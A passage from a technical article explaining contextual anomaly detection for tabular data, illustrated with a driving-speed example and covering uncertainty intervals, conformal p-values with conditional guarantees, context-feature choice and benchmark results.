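s(x, y) = (y − m₁(x)) exp(−m₂(x) + σ₂²(x)/2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two processes and σ₂² is the variance of the second. To measure the epistemic uncertainty, Bindini and colleagues draw many samples of f₁ and f₂ and find the shortest interval that contains 95% of the resulting scores. They call its width i(x, y).

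We can approximate this for the driving log with ordinary standard errors. On ice, the average speed is uncertain by about 0.6 km/h and the spread by about 5%. In the flood, the average is uncertain by about 2.2 km/h and the spread by about 32%. The table compares two cars, each 2.5 standard deviations above the average for its road.

| Car | Expected score | 95% interval | Chance that the score exceeds 2 |
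|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, icy | 2.50 | 2.2 to 2.8 | Over 99% |
| 37.5 km/h, flooded | 2.63 | 1.0 to 4.6 | About 72% |

A plain Z-score would be the same for both cars. The intervals show that the first car's speed is clearly unusual, while the second's could be ordinary or extreme.

The expected score is slightly higher in the flood because of the factor exp(σ₂²/2), which grows as the spread becomes more uncertain. Here it adds only 5%, but if the logarithm of the spread had a standard deviation of 1, it would add 65%. Ranking cases by the expected score alone would therefore give some extra weight to rare contexts, the same kind of mistake a joint detector makes.

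The interval's width also depends on behaviour. It is about 2.0 for a car doing 25 km/h in the flood, compared with 3.6 for the car doing 37.5 km/h. Because the score divides the residual by the spread, uncertainty in the spread matters more when the residual is large. The width therefore reflects more than context novelty, the rarity of the context itself.

### Setting uncertain cases aside

Bindini and colleagues tested whether the intervals identify unreliable scores. They used five public datasets in which they had altered the behaviour of some records to create artificial anomalies. One rule set aside the 5% of cases with the widest intervals, and another used an isolation forest to set aside the 5% with the oddest contexts. They then measured how well the normalcy score ranked the remaining 95% under each rule.

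They reported the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC). The table below gives the PR AUC. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. A perfect ranking has a PR AUC of 1, and a random one scores close to the share of anomalies in the data.

| Dataset | All cases | Without the widest intervals | Without the oddest contexts |
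|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Concrete | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Synchronous machines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Yachts | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Removing the cases with the widest intervals improved the result on every dataset that left room for improvement. Removing those with the oddest contexts helped much less, and on the concrete and yachts datasets it gave a lower result than keeping all cases. The differences are not large. On Abalone, a dataset of measurements of 4,177 shellfish, the gap between the two rules is 0.05, while the scores for all cases had a standard deviation of 0.04 across five sets of artificial anomalies. The agreement between datasets is therefore more convincing than any single comparison.

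It is less clear why the first rule works better. Because intervals widen as behaviour becomes more extreme, the rule could remove some anomalies along with the cases in sparse contexts. PR AUC depends on how common anomalies are among the remaining cases, so it would help to know how many anomalies each rule removed.

Bindini and colleagues also compared the ranking of interval widths with rankings of context rarity from three standard detectors. The rank correlations were between 0.60 and 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Intervals therefore tend to be wider in rarer contexts, as they should, but the rankings are far from identical.

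A study of the aorta suggests reporting the probability that a patient's score exceeds 2, the usual clinical cut-off. Among patients with an abnormal heart valve whose expected score was below 2, 82 had a non-zero probability of exceeding it for one measurement of the aorta and 48 did for the other. These counts are hard to interpret, because a continuous distribution without an upper limit gives every patient some chance of exceeding 2, however small. A count of patients whose probability is above, say, 10% would be more useful to a cardiologist deciding whom to examine again.

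The intervals also depend on the model's assumptions. The normalcy score assumes that behaviour in each context follows a normal distribution whose mean and spread change smoothly. On the city street where cars either stand still or do about 50 km/h, thousands of records would give a car doing 25 km/h a narrow interval around a score of zero, even though that speed is unusual there.

### Conformal p-values

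*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that an analyst who sets an alarm threshold on an ordinary anomaly score usually doesn't know how many false alarms it will cause until the system is in use. Conformal methods solve this by comparing each new score with scores from known normal cases.

The analyst first trains a detector on one part of the normal data and keeps another part, the calibration set, for later. The detector then scores every calibration case. For a new case, Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a formula equivalent to

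p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. If the new case is normal and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of n + 1 scores. An alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 will therefore go off for at most 5% of normal cases, on average. This holds for any scoring model, even a bad one, although a bad one will also miss most anomalies.

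With 19 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 (0.05), reached when the new case scores higher than all of them. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases. If the manager uses half of the 200 icy records for training and the other 100 for calibration, a car on ice can set off an alarm at the 1% level only by scoring higher than all 100. With only five flooded records, the p-value can't go below 1/6, even if the manager uses all five for calibration. A car doing 100 km/h in a flood would then get the same p-value as one only slightly faster than the five recorded cars.

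The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets that the manager might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports that the p-values can be systematically wrong for many users with "unlucky" calibration sets, and proposes more cautious p-values that hold with high probability for the set at hand. With 19 cases, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 scores fall below the top tenth of normal scores, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. So about one manager in seven would have a false-alarm rate at least twice the intended one, and that rate would apply to every new car.

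Vovk gives a general bound for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set is no more than

α + √(−ln δ / (2n)),

where α is the level the analyst chose. For 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.039. To be 95% sure of a rate below 5%, the manager would have to set α at about 1.1%. Vovk notes that this bound is rather crude and also gives a sharper one based on the binomial distribution.

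### A low overall rate can hide a high rate on ice

The basic conformal guarantee limits the false-alarm rate over all driving together, but not on each kind of road. A detector could raise false alarms on half of all normal icy driving and none elsewhere, and its overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%, because ice makes up only 2% of the log. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, so neither group has reason to treat 5% as its probability of error.

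Suppose the score is a speed's distance from the average across the whole log, which is about 89 km/h. A conformal threshold of 1% then flags speeds below about 39 km/h or above about 139 km/h. This flags about 43% of normal drivers on ice and nearly everyone driving in a flood.

A score that accounts for the road but assumes the same spread of speeds everywhere misses most of the reckless drivers on ice, and conformal calibration does not correct this. With a 1% threshold, it flags drivers on ice only once they reach about 78 km/h. Its overall false-alarm rate is still correct, as is that of the other detector, which overwhelms the manager with alarms about careful drivers on ice.

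Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, show that joint detection has the first fault even when context and behaviour are independent. In their example, x and y are unrelated normal variables, and the smallest region that contains 90% of cases is a circle. Since x gives no information about y, a sensible rule would accept the same range of y at every x. The circle instead accepts about 97% of cases at the average x, about 56% at 2 standard deviations from it, and none beyond about 2.15.

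### Why no detector can guarantee every context

Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, proved that when the context is continuous, such as the temperature of the road surface, no useful method can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every context separately for any distribution of speeds. The manager would want the guarantee to hold for any distribution because the true one is unknown.

To see why, suppose two fleets drive identically except in a very narrow range of temperatures, such as −3.001°C to −3.000°C. The log probably contains no records from that range. Within it, the first fleet drives as it does at nearby temperatures, but the second drives at speeds spread evenly between 0 and a million km/h. The second fleet is unrealistic, but a guarantee that holds for any distribution has to cover it.

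The two fleets would nearly always produce the same log, so the detector would have to treat a new car in this range the same way for both. To keep its false-alarm rate below 1% for the second fleet, it must accept almost every speed up to a million km/h, so it must do the same for the first. The same argument works for any number larger than a million, so the range of accepted speeds has to be infinitely long.

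Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a detector can keep its false-alarm rate at a chosen level in every context by ignoring the data. A detector that flags 1% of cars at random is useless, but its false-alarm rate is 1% at every temperature.

The theorem does not apply to a context that has positive probability, such as "icy", because many cars can share exactly that value. Vovk explains that one can calibrate on the records that match the context and ignore the rest. Floods are difficult only because records are scarce, whereas an exact temperature may never have a matching record, however long the fleet drives.

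The theorem also allows methods that make assumptions. Vovk mentions useful predictors with guarantees in every context for data that follow a linear model with normal errors. Kernels, forests and Gaussian processes all assume that similar contexts produce similar behaviour, which rules out the absurd fleet. The impossibility results mean that some such assumption is necessary, and that the data alone can't confirm it in every context. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that similar limits apply to estimating simpler quantities, the conditional mean or median, which most residual methods start from.

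Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee would be possible. In their example, a doctor tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. The weaker guarantee would require them to be right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients.

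A low enough overall error rate also limits the error rate in every sufficiently large group. If the ranges are wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, they are wrong for at most 5% of any group containing a tenth of the patients, even if every error falls in that group. In general, an overall error rate of at most αδ guarantees a rate of at most α in every group with a share of at least δ. But the ranges must be much wider, because they have to be right for 99.5% of patients instead of 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous contexts, no method with this guarantee can give substantially narrower ranges.

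To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 2% of the driving log, the manager would have to set the overall rate to 0.02%. No car could then set off an alarm until the manager had at least 4,999 calibration records. Even with a perfect model, the cut-off would rise from about 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations, so a car doing 65 km/h on ice would no longer set off an alarm.

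The guarantee is so demanding because it covers every conceivable group, including ones few doctors or fleet managers would care about, such as all temperatures whose third decimal place is a 7.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

A guarantee becomes practical once the analyst chooses the groups in advance. The simplest method divides the contexts into separate categories and calculates each p-value using only calibration cases from the same category:

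p = (1 + number in the category that score at least as high) / (1 + number in the category).

Vovk proved that this limits the false-alarm rate within each category. The manager could also use different levels, such as 5% on ice and 1% on dry roads, accepting more false alarms where speeding is more dangerous.

Lei and Wasserman extend this to continuous contexts by dividing them into small cells. Each cell has a positive probability, so the theorem does not rule out a guarantee for it. For temperature, a cell might run from −5°C to 0°C. The guarantee is only an average over the cell, so drivers at −5°C could have far more false alarms than drivers at 0°C. Smaller cells reduce this problem but contain fewer records. They also show that, if the distribution changes smoothly, their method approaches correct rates in every context as the data increase and the cells shrink.

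Unlike separate categories, real groups often overlap. A car may be on an icy road, on a steep hill and in the dark. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a threshold for every chosen group that contains the car and using the most lenient one. This is safe, but it can be slow to compute and may raise very few alarms. They show that the number of records, n, limits how complicated the collection of groups can be. Roughly, if the collection is flexible enough to pick out almost any combination of 2n + 2 contexts, the manager can do no better than the very lenient threshold needed to cover all groups.

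Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, offer a less wasteful method. They start from the fact that a detector has the correct rate in every context if and only if

E[f(x) (A − α)] = 0 for every function f,

where A is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the intended false-alarm rate, and E is the average over normal cases. The function f gives more weight to some contexts than others. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation describes the overall rate. If f is 1 on ice and 0 elsewhere, it describes the rate on ice. Since no useful detector can satisfy the equation for every f, Gibbs and colleagues choose a limited family of functions and satisfy it for those.

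Their method fits a threshold that varies with the context, using quantile regression on the calibration scores with the same family of functions. The fit also includes the new case, with a trial value for its unknown score, so that the method treats it exactly like the calibration cases. The groups in the family may overlap.

For a group G, the false-alarm rate is then at most α. If the scores are continuous, it is also at least

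α − (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of cases in G).

Suppose the manager uses 10,000 calibration records, one group for each of the three road conditions, and a level of 5%. On ice, the last term is about 1.5%, so the false-alarm rate is between 3.5% and 5%. In floods, the term is about 60%, so the formula allows any rate from zero to 5%, and the detector could never raise an alarm in a flood and still satisfy it. A randomised version achieves exactly 5% in each group, but when a group has few records, many of its alarms will depend on chance.

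The same method can also handle changes in how common each context is. If the fleet spends 30% of a harsh winter on ice, the guarantee still holds as long as the family includes the three roads and drivers behave as before on each. It no longer holds if drivers become bolder on ice with practice, because that changes p(y | x).

When the analyst knows exactly how the contexts will change, a weighted p-value is enough. *ConfHit* (2026) describes a version in which each calibration case counts in proportion to how much more common its context will become:

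p = (w(new case) + total weight of calibration cases that score at least as high) / total weight of all cases, including the new one.

Suppose floods will rise from 0.05% to 10% of driving. Each flooded record would then get a weight of about 200. With 10,000 calibration records, the smallest possible p-value for a car in a flood would be about 200/10,200, or 2%. Without weights it would be about 0.01%, because the car would mostly be compared with cars on dry roads. The weighted p-value is therefore too high to raise an alarm at the 1% level, which is correct because five flooded records are too little evidence for one.

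Gibbs and colleagues also allow families flexible enough to describe almost any change in the contexts. Their method can't guarantee exact rates for these, but it can estimate how far the actual rates will be from the target. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that Gibbs and colleagues' method produced ranges significantly larger than optimal, partly because its guarantee is stronger. Larger ranges make an anomaly detector miss more anomalies. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups that may depend on behaviour as well as context.

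The manager still has to choose between two unsatisfactory ways to group the flood records. On their own, the five records are too few to produce an alarm at the 5% level, whatever the speed. Combining them with the ice records gives a "slippery" category of 205 records, which is enough for alarms. But floods make up only 2.4% of that category, so the detector could flag every careful driver in a flood without flagging more than 5% of the category. Until more data arrive, it may be better to send every flood record to a person, with a note that the road condition is rare and the speed has not been judged.

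## Which features should count as context?

The methods so far depend on someone having put the road condition in x and the speed in y. Suppose the cars also record how fast their wheels turn, and the fleet manager adds this rotation rate to the context to improve the predictions. The predictions do improve, because a model can work out the speed almost exactly from the rotation rate, on any road. For example, a wheel with a circumference of 2 metres turns 8.33 times a second at 60 km/h. But the car doing 60 km/h on ice now has a residual near zero, as would a car doing 140 km/h on ice. No speed is anomalous any more, because the model compares each car with others whose wheels turn at the same rate.

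The new detector can still find skids and broken speedometers, but not speeding. If a driver brakes hard on ice and the wheels lock, the rotation rate drops to zero while the car slides on at 60 km/h, and the detector flags it. The manager couldn't tell from the fit that the detector misses speeding, because smaller prediction errors normally mean a better model.

### Consequences, causes and excuses

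Wheel rotation fails as context because it follows from the driver's choice of speed, which is what the manager wants to judge. A less exact consequence does the same damage in part. Suppose a microphone records the noise in the car, and the noise reveals the speed to within a standard error of 3 km/h. For a car doing 60 km/h on ice and making the usual noise for that speed, the best prediction is now about 57.5 km/h, with a spread of 2.8 km/h. Its Z-score falls from 2.5 to 0.9. In general, if behaviour has a standard deviation σ within a context and the consequence reveals it with an error s, the Z-score of such a case shrinks by the factor

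s / √(σ² + s²),

which is zero for a perfect indicator and close to 1 for a very poor one.

Speed also affects whether the car crashes. Fast cars are probably common among those that crashed on ice, so a manager who compared crashed cars only with each other would find high speeds fairly normal.

Causes of the behaviour, such as ice, darkness and a heavy load, are safer to use as context because a driver's speed doesn't affect them. But not every cause belongs there. If the log recorded alcohol levels, a model that used them would compare drunk drivers with other drunk drivers and fail to flag those who drove as badly as the rest. It is more useful to ask whether the manager would accept the feature as an excuse, which depends on the purpose. If the context includes the driver's identity, someone who does 60 km/h on ice every day looks normal. That would hide a dangerous driver, but it would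 help detect that a stranger has taken the car.

Irrelevant features do no harm in principle, but they leave fewer records for each estimate. If the manager splits the 200 icy records by ten car colours, the average speed for each colour is uncertain by about 1.8 km/h instead of 0.6. Irrelevant features also distort any comparison based on distance. With Gower's distance over ten features, an icy record and a dry record that match in everything else are 0.1 apart, while two icy records that differ only in the car's colour and make are 0.2 apart, so the dry record counts as the better match.

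Leaving out a relevant feature can hide anomalies. Suppose half the cars on ice have studded tyres and average 46 km/h, while the rest have ordinary tyres and average 34 km/h, and each group has a standard deviation of 5.3 km/h. Together they have the average of 40 km/h and standard deviation of 8 km/h used so far. A car on ordinary tyres doing 50 km/h is 3 standard deviations above the average for its tyres but only 1.25 above the average for all cars on ice. If the log doesn't record tyre type, the manager can't distinguish this driver from one doing the same speed on studded tyres.

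A feature can also seem to need to be both behaviour and context. Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Wisdom of the Contexts*, give the example of a heating system. High heat consumption is suspicious in summer, so consumption is the behaviour and outdoor temperature is its context. A broken valve lets too much hot water through the pipes, but high flow is normal when consumption is high. To detect the broken valve, the analyst has to judge flow against consumption, which is now the context. They conclude that no single context can reveal both faults.

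This holds for detectors that judge behaviour features one at a time or ignore how they depend on each other. A joint model of the behaviour features can find both faults with temperature as the only context, because

p(consumption, flow | temperature) = p(consumption | temperature) × p(flow | consumption, temperature).

The first factor is small for the wasteful household, and the second is small for the broken valve. The analyst still has to know that temperature is the condition and the other two features are not. With hundreds of columns, it becomes hard to judge which features are conditions.

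### Predicting every feature from the others

Some methods avoid the choice by giving every feature both roles. The dependency-based methods mentioned earlier do this by training one model per feature to predict it from all the others. An early version is called cross-feature analysis. *FRaC* (Noto, Brodley and Slonim, 2011) trains these models on normal cases and flags new cases whose feature values they predict poorly.

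One way to measure disagreement is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the observed value. If zⱼ is the value of feature j, the total is

S = Σ [−log p(zⱼ | all the other features) − Hⱼ], summed over all features j,

where Hⱼ is the average surprisal of that feature among normal cases. A feature that is always hard to predict therefore adds nothing on average. Subtracting Hⱼ doesn't change the order of complete records, since every record loses the same amount. It matters when values are missing, because a missing value can then count as zero, neither surprising nor reassuring.

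*RFOD* (Ang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a random forest to predict each feature, with classification for categorical features and regression for numeric ones. It discards trees that predict poorly on records they were not trained on. It then scores each cell of the table by the distance between its observed and predicted values. A record's score is a weighted average of its cell scores, with less weight on cells where the trees' predictions differ more.

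Testing each feature in turn, with the others as context, spares the analyst the difficult decision of which features to treat as context. It also identifies the value that looks wrong, and it can find faults in features that the analyst would have treated as context. For example, if a road sensor reports ice while the car is travelling at 90 km/h, the road reading is the suspicious value.

The drawback is that the score now also depends on how hard the context is to predict. In the driving log, S has one term for the speed given the road and another for the road given the speed. The next table leaves out the constants Hⱼ.

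| Car | Surprisal of the speed | Surprisal of the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h, dry | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| 25 km/h, flooded | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 35 km/h, flooded | 4.5 | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| 60 km/h, icy | 6.1 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

The careful driver in the flood scores much lower here than under the joint test, which added 7.6 for the rarity of the flood, because a flood is not a very surprising road condition at 25 km/h. But a driver doing 35 km/h in the flood, only 2 standard deviations above the average, scores nearly as high as the one doing 60 km/h on ice, and more than half of that score comes from the road condition. A rare context raises the score to the extent that the rest of the record fails to predict it. The flood would add the full 7.6 if the other features did not help predict it, and very little if the log also had a rain gauge that predicted floods well.

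Wheel rotation is a problem for these methods too. When the log includes it, speed and rotation predict each other, so both terms are about the same for every car. Only the surprisal of the road distinguishes the cars, so 35 km/h in a flood (5.1) ranks as more unusual than 60 km/h on ice (4.4).

Ang and colleagues' weights could reduce false alarms during floods, because trees trained on few floods will often give conflicting results for them. They would also lower the anomaly score of someone driving recklessly during a flood.

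A small difference in design can restore the conditional test. One tool, as described on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, predicts each numeric variable from all the others with a random forest and flags large scaled errors. If a log records the road as dry, icy or flooded, the tool uses that category to predict speed but never tests the category. If the log recorded a numeric grip reading instead, the tool would test that as well as speed. Whether a flood could raise an alarm would then depend on how someone encoded the road condition.

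### Letting the data choose

*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* keeps the split between context and behaviour and proposes a way to choose it automatically. The method considers each feature in turn as the only context feature and treats the rest as behaviour. The paper uses a single context feature because it is easy to interpret and because combining several would leave too few records in each group.

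Its model is a conditional Wasserstein autoencoder. The network first turns every value, including numbers, into a category with its own list of 16 learned numbers. An encoder compresses the lists for context and behaviour into a code of 64 numbers. A decoder receives the code and the context and tries to reconstruct the behaviour features. Training minimises

Σ CE(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λ MMD(prior, codes), summed over the behaviour features i.

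CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the true value. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far the distribution of the codes is from a chosen one, such as a normal distribution, and λ sets the weight of this term. The anomaly score is the sum of the cross-entropies, without the MMD term. This network gives the same score every time, whereas the more common variational autoencoder draws its codes at random and needs several draws for a stable score.

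To choose the context, the analyst trains one copy of the model for each candidate feature and another with no context. Each copy makes a single pass through the training data, about 4% of the full training. The analyst then compares the copies on a second set of mostly normal records and keeps the one with the lowest average of

−log p(y | c) − log p(c),

where c is the value of the candidate feature and a simple count gives p(c). For a census dataset with 38 features, the whole search takes about 18 minutes. Without the second term, a feature would stop costing anything once it became context, so the search would favour whichever feature was hardest to predict.

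The two terms add up to −log p(c, y), the joint rarity of the whole record. By the definition of conditional probability, p(road) p(speed | road) and p(speed) p(road | speed) both equal p(road, speed). If every copy learned its distribution perfectly, the average for the driving log would therefore be about 4.2 whether the road or the speed was the context. Wheel rotation would tie with them in a log that included it. Any difference between candidates must come from how well the network has learned each version after one pass. The search therefore finds the split that is easiest to learn, which need not be the one a manager looking for speeders would want.

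The reconstruction error is also only a rough substitute for −log p(y | c), because the encoder receives the behaviour as input. A network that copied its input perfectly would reconstruct 60 km/h on ice as accurately as 40 km/h.

In the paper's tests, the search picked the feature that led to the best detection on only one of eight datasets. The method had its largest gain on the solar flare data, where the search chose the number of small, common "C-class" flares that a region of the sun produced. That feature looks more like an outcome than a condition, but an outcome can be good context when the anomalies lie in the link between action and outcome, as in a skid.

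If only one feature counts as context, all the others are treated as behaviour and checked for unusual values. For example, if the search chose the road as context, the detector would check the temperature, hour and rainfall as well as the speed, and it could flag a careful driver because the hour was unusual.

### Where the advantage of conditioning comes from

The paper justifies its approach partly by the law of total variance, because departures from normal stand out more when the context leaves little variation in behaviour. But choosing context to minimise that variation would mean choosing wheel rotation, which reduces the variance to zero. Conditioning helps only if it removes the differences the manager would excuse and leaves those the manager wants to find, and the variance alone does not distinguish between them.

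An accurate joint model p(x, y) also determines p(y | x), so it contains the information that a conditional model provides. Any advantage of the conditional model must therefore come from easier estimation or from how the analyst uses the result, including the choice of thresholds.

The paper divides each score by the highest training score in the same context, which puts contexts with different spreads on one scale. Its method differs from the ordinary autoencoder in both model and scaling, so comparing the two methods does not show how much each difference contributes.

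The highest training score is also a poor reference point for a rare context. Even if the network scores old and new records alike, a new normal case has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all n earlier ones. The chance is about one in 9,800 on dry roads, one in 200 on ice and one in 6 in the flood. The paper varies a common cut-off when it measures performance, but flooded cars start much closer to it than cars on dry roads, so the threshold reintroduces the effect of the road's rarity that conditioning removed from the score.

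### Several contexts and a few labels

A few labelled cases might show which split is useful if unlabelled data can't. Calikus and colleagues' method, WisCon (short for "wisdom of the contexts"), starts from every possible split. A table with d features has 2ᵈ − 2 splits, since each feature can go on either side and neither side may be empty. Ten features give 1,022 splits, and twenty give over a million.

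For each split, WisCon groups the records by their context features and runs an isolation forest on the behaviour features within each group. It converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and counts anything from 0.9 upwards as an anomaly. An expert then labels a small number of records, between 20 and 100 in the tests. If a split disagrees with a weighted share ε of these labels, its importance is

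I = ½ ln((1 − ε) / ε).

This formula comes from AdaBoost, a method for combining weak classifiers. It gives zero to a split that is right half the time and a negative value to a worse one. WisCon drops the splits with negative importance and averages the scores of the others, weighted by I.

The next table shows how this could work for the car doing 60 km/h on ice, with invented errors and scores.

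| Context | Error on labelled cases | Importance | Score of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road condition | 10% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Temperature | 30% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Colour of the car | 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wheel rotation | 60% | −0.20 (dropped) | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.91, so the car counts as an anomaly. A plain average of the four scores would be 0.54. The expert only has to label some speeding cars as anomalies, without specifying which features are context. The split based on wheel rotation then loses its influence because it misses those cars.

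Labelling takes effort, so the choice of records to label matters. If 1% of the records are anomalies, a random sample of 20 will include one only about 18% of the time. Calikus and colleagues reason that anomalies flagged by just a few splits are the most useful for deciding which splits to keep. But normal records are also flagged by few splits, and there are far more of them. WisCon therefore favours records that about half of the splits flag, with each split weighted by its current importance. When one of these records turns out to be an anomaly, the splits that flagged it gain weight. For other anomalies that the same splits flag, the weighted share of splits flagging them then rises towards half, which makes them more likely to be labelled next.

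With this strategy, records that turn out to be normal get no weight in ε, so the importance of a split depends only on the anomalies it misses, not on its false alarms. The fixed cut-off of 0.9 limits how many records a split can flag, but it does not distinguish a split with sensible alarms from one that adds many pointless ones.

Averaging scores over all splits can also hide an anomaly that only one split reveals. An alternative is to take the highest score, as the earlier method ConOut does. Calikus and colleagues object that, with enough contexts, almost any normal record will look strange in one of them. If each of 100 independent splits flagged 1% of normal records, about 63% of normal records would be flagged at least once. Real splits overlap heavily, so the true figure would be lower, but taking the highest score would still add false alarms.

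When a table has 15 or more features, WisCon first uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the ten weighted sums that vary most. This keeps the number of splits manageable, but one of these sums could mix road condition with speed, which would make it impossible to say what the context was.

### When the log does not record the context

If the road sensor fails, the manager could compare each car with every kind of road. But as the discussion of *Out of Context* explained, keeping the best match would miss the fast driver on ice, and keeping the worst would flag an ordinary driver on a dry road. Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue that a detector should instead infer the context from other evidence. In their museum example, a camera shows a person in a gallery at night. The hour and the museum's rules establish that it is closed, and the image suggests, with some uncertainty, who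 the person is. Together these indicate whether the person is allowed to be there, so the detector can treat a member of staff on patrol as normal and a stranger as anomalous.

If e is the evidence about the road, such as the air temperature and recent rain, the distribution of speed becomes an average over the possible roads:

p(y | e) = Σ p(c | e) p(y | c), summed over all road conditions c.

This differs from the marginal distribution because the weights change as the evidence changes. The evidence must be strong for a high speed to look unusual. If the manager is 70% sure of ice and otherwise expects a dry road, the chance of a speed of at least 60 km/h is about 30%, because nearly all cars on dry roads are that fast. At 99% certainty it is 1.6%, compared with 0.6% on a road that is definitely icy. Even then, a car going that fast is more likely to be on a dry road than an icy one.

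The speed itself must not be used to infer the road condition. Judged by its speed alone, a car doing 60 km/h has a 98.8% chance of being on a dry road, where that speed is merely slow, so a driver going recklessly fast on ice would be missed. The same thing can happen unnoticed when a model has to discover hidden contexts. *Out of Context* warns that, without further constraints, the groups a model finds need not match any meaningful condition. In a log with no road sensor, the groups might be fast cars and slow cars, which would put the fastest drivers on ice in the same group as ordinary drivers on dry roads.

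## How well do these methods work in tests?

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need data in which they already know the anomalies. Few tables come with labels for contextual anomalies, so most tests use injected anomalies, normal records that the researchers have altered themselves. The usual procedure comes from Li and van Leeuwen's work on QCAD, and Bindini and colleagues set it out in steps:

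1. Rescale the behaviour feature so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a small number of records at random.
3. Move the behaviour of each chosen record up or down by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.5.
4. Leave the context features alone.

The detector then ranks all the records, and a good one puts the altered records at the top.

If speeds in the second driving log range from 0 to 150 km/h, each altered speed moves by between 15 and 75 km/h. A car doing 40 km/h on ice might end up at 85 km/h, which is a realistic anomaly, or at −20 km/h, which is impossible. The size of the shift also depends on the overall range of speeds, not on how much speeds normally vary on each road. On dry roads it is between 1 and 5 standard deviations. About 27% of the altered dry-road records would still be within 2 standard deviations of the dry-road average, compared with about 6% on ice. No detector could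 reliably pick out these records, so even a perfect model of p(y | x) would have a PR AUC below 1. By this calculation, the procedure can still leave some altered records normal for their context, a fault in Song and colleagues' earlier procedure that Bindini and colleagues say it corrects.

Choosing records at random also means that the test mostly measures performance in common contexts, although the case for conditional methods rests largely on rare ones. Of 100 altered records in the driving log, about 98 would be on dry roads and two on ice, and only about one test in 20 would include a flooded road. A detector that never flagged speeding on ice would miss only about 2% of the anomalies.

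### Five datasets with one behaviour feature

Bindini and colleagues compared the normalcy score with eight other detectors on five public datasets. They injected anomalies into each dataset by altering a single behaviour feature, such as the strength of concrete or the number of rings in an abalone's shell, and repeated this with five sets of anomalies. The table gives the average PR AUC.

| Detector | Abalone | Concrete | Synchronous machines | Fish toxicity | Yachts |
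|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Normalcy score with a single spread | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Z-score from a straight line | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Altman's second regression | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| QCAD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| ROCOD | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
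| Histogram-based score | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Isolation forest | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The last three detectors do not separate context from behaviour. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around a case with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) scores how rare each feature's value is separately, then adds up the scores.

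The normalcy score came first or tied for first on every dataset except concrete, where QCAD did slightly better. The plain Z-score uses only a straight line and one standard deviation, yet it averaged 0.64 over the five datasets, the same as QCAD. Bindini and colleagues believe that nobody had included a Z-score in such a comparison before. If so, researchers had not checked whether their complicated methods beat the formula that doctors already used.

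On the yacht data, letting the spread vary with context is worth the extra complexity. With a single spread for all contexts, the normalcy score's PR AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.57, close to that of the Z-score, while its ROC AUC falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. Most yachts keep roughly the right order, but a single spread probably pushes normal yachts from highly variable contexts to the top of the list, where PR AUC is most sensitive to mistakes. On Abalone, a varying spread makes almost no difference to the normalcy score, and Altman's second regression does worse than the single spread it replaces, at 0.48 against 0.57.

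The detectors without a separate context did worse on average. Bindini and colleagues conclude that they did so consistently, but LOF beat QCAD on Abalone, and HBOS and the isolation forest were very slightly ahead of ROCOD on yachts.

Abalone is also a strange test because ring counts are whole numbers, but the random shifts almost always produce fractions. A rule that flagged every fractional count would find all the injected anomalies and nothing else, for a PR AUC of 1, using no other information about the abalones. None of the detectors in the table checks for fractions, so this did not decide the result. But whole numbers could have hurt QCAD, which scores a value by the distance between neighbouring percentiles. With ring counts, many neighbouring percentiles are identical and the others are at least a whole ring apart.

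### Twenty datasets and thirteen rivals

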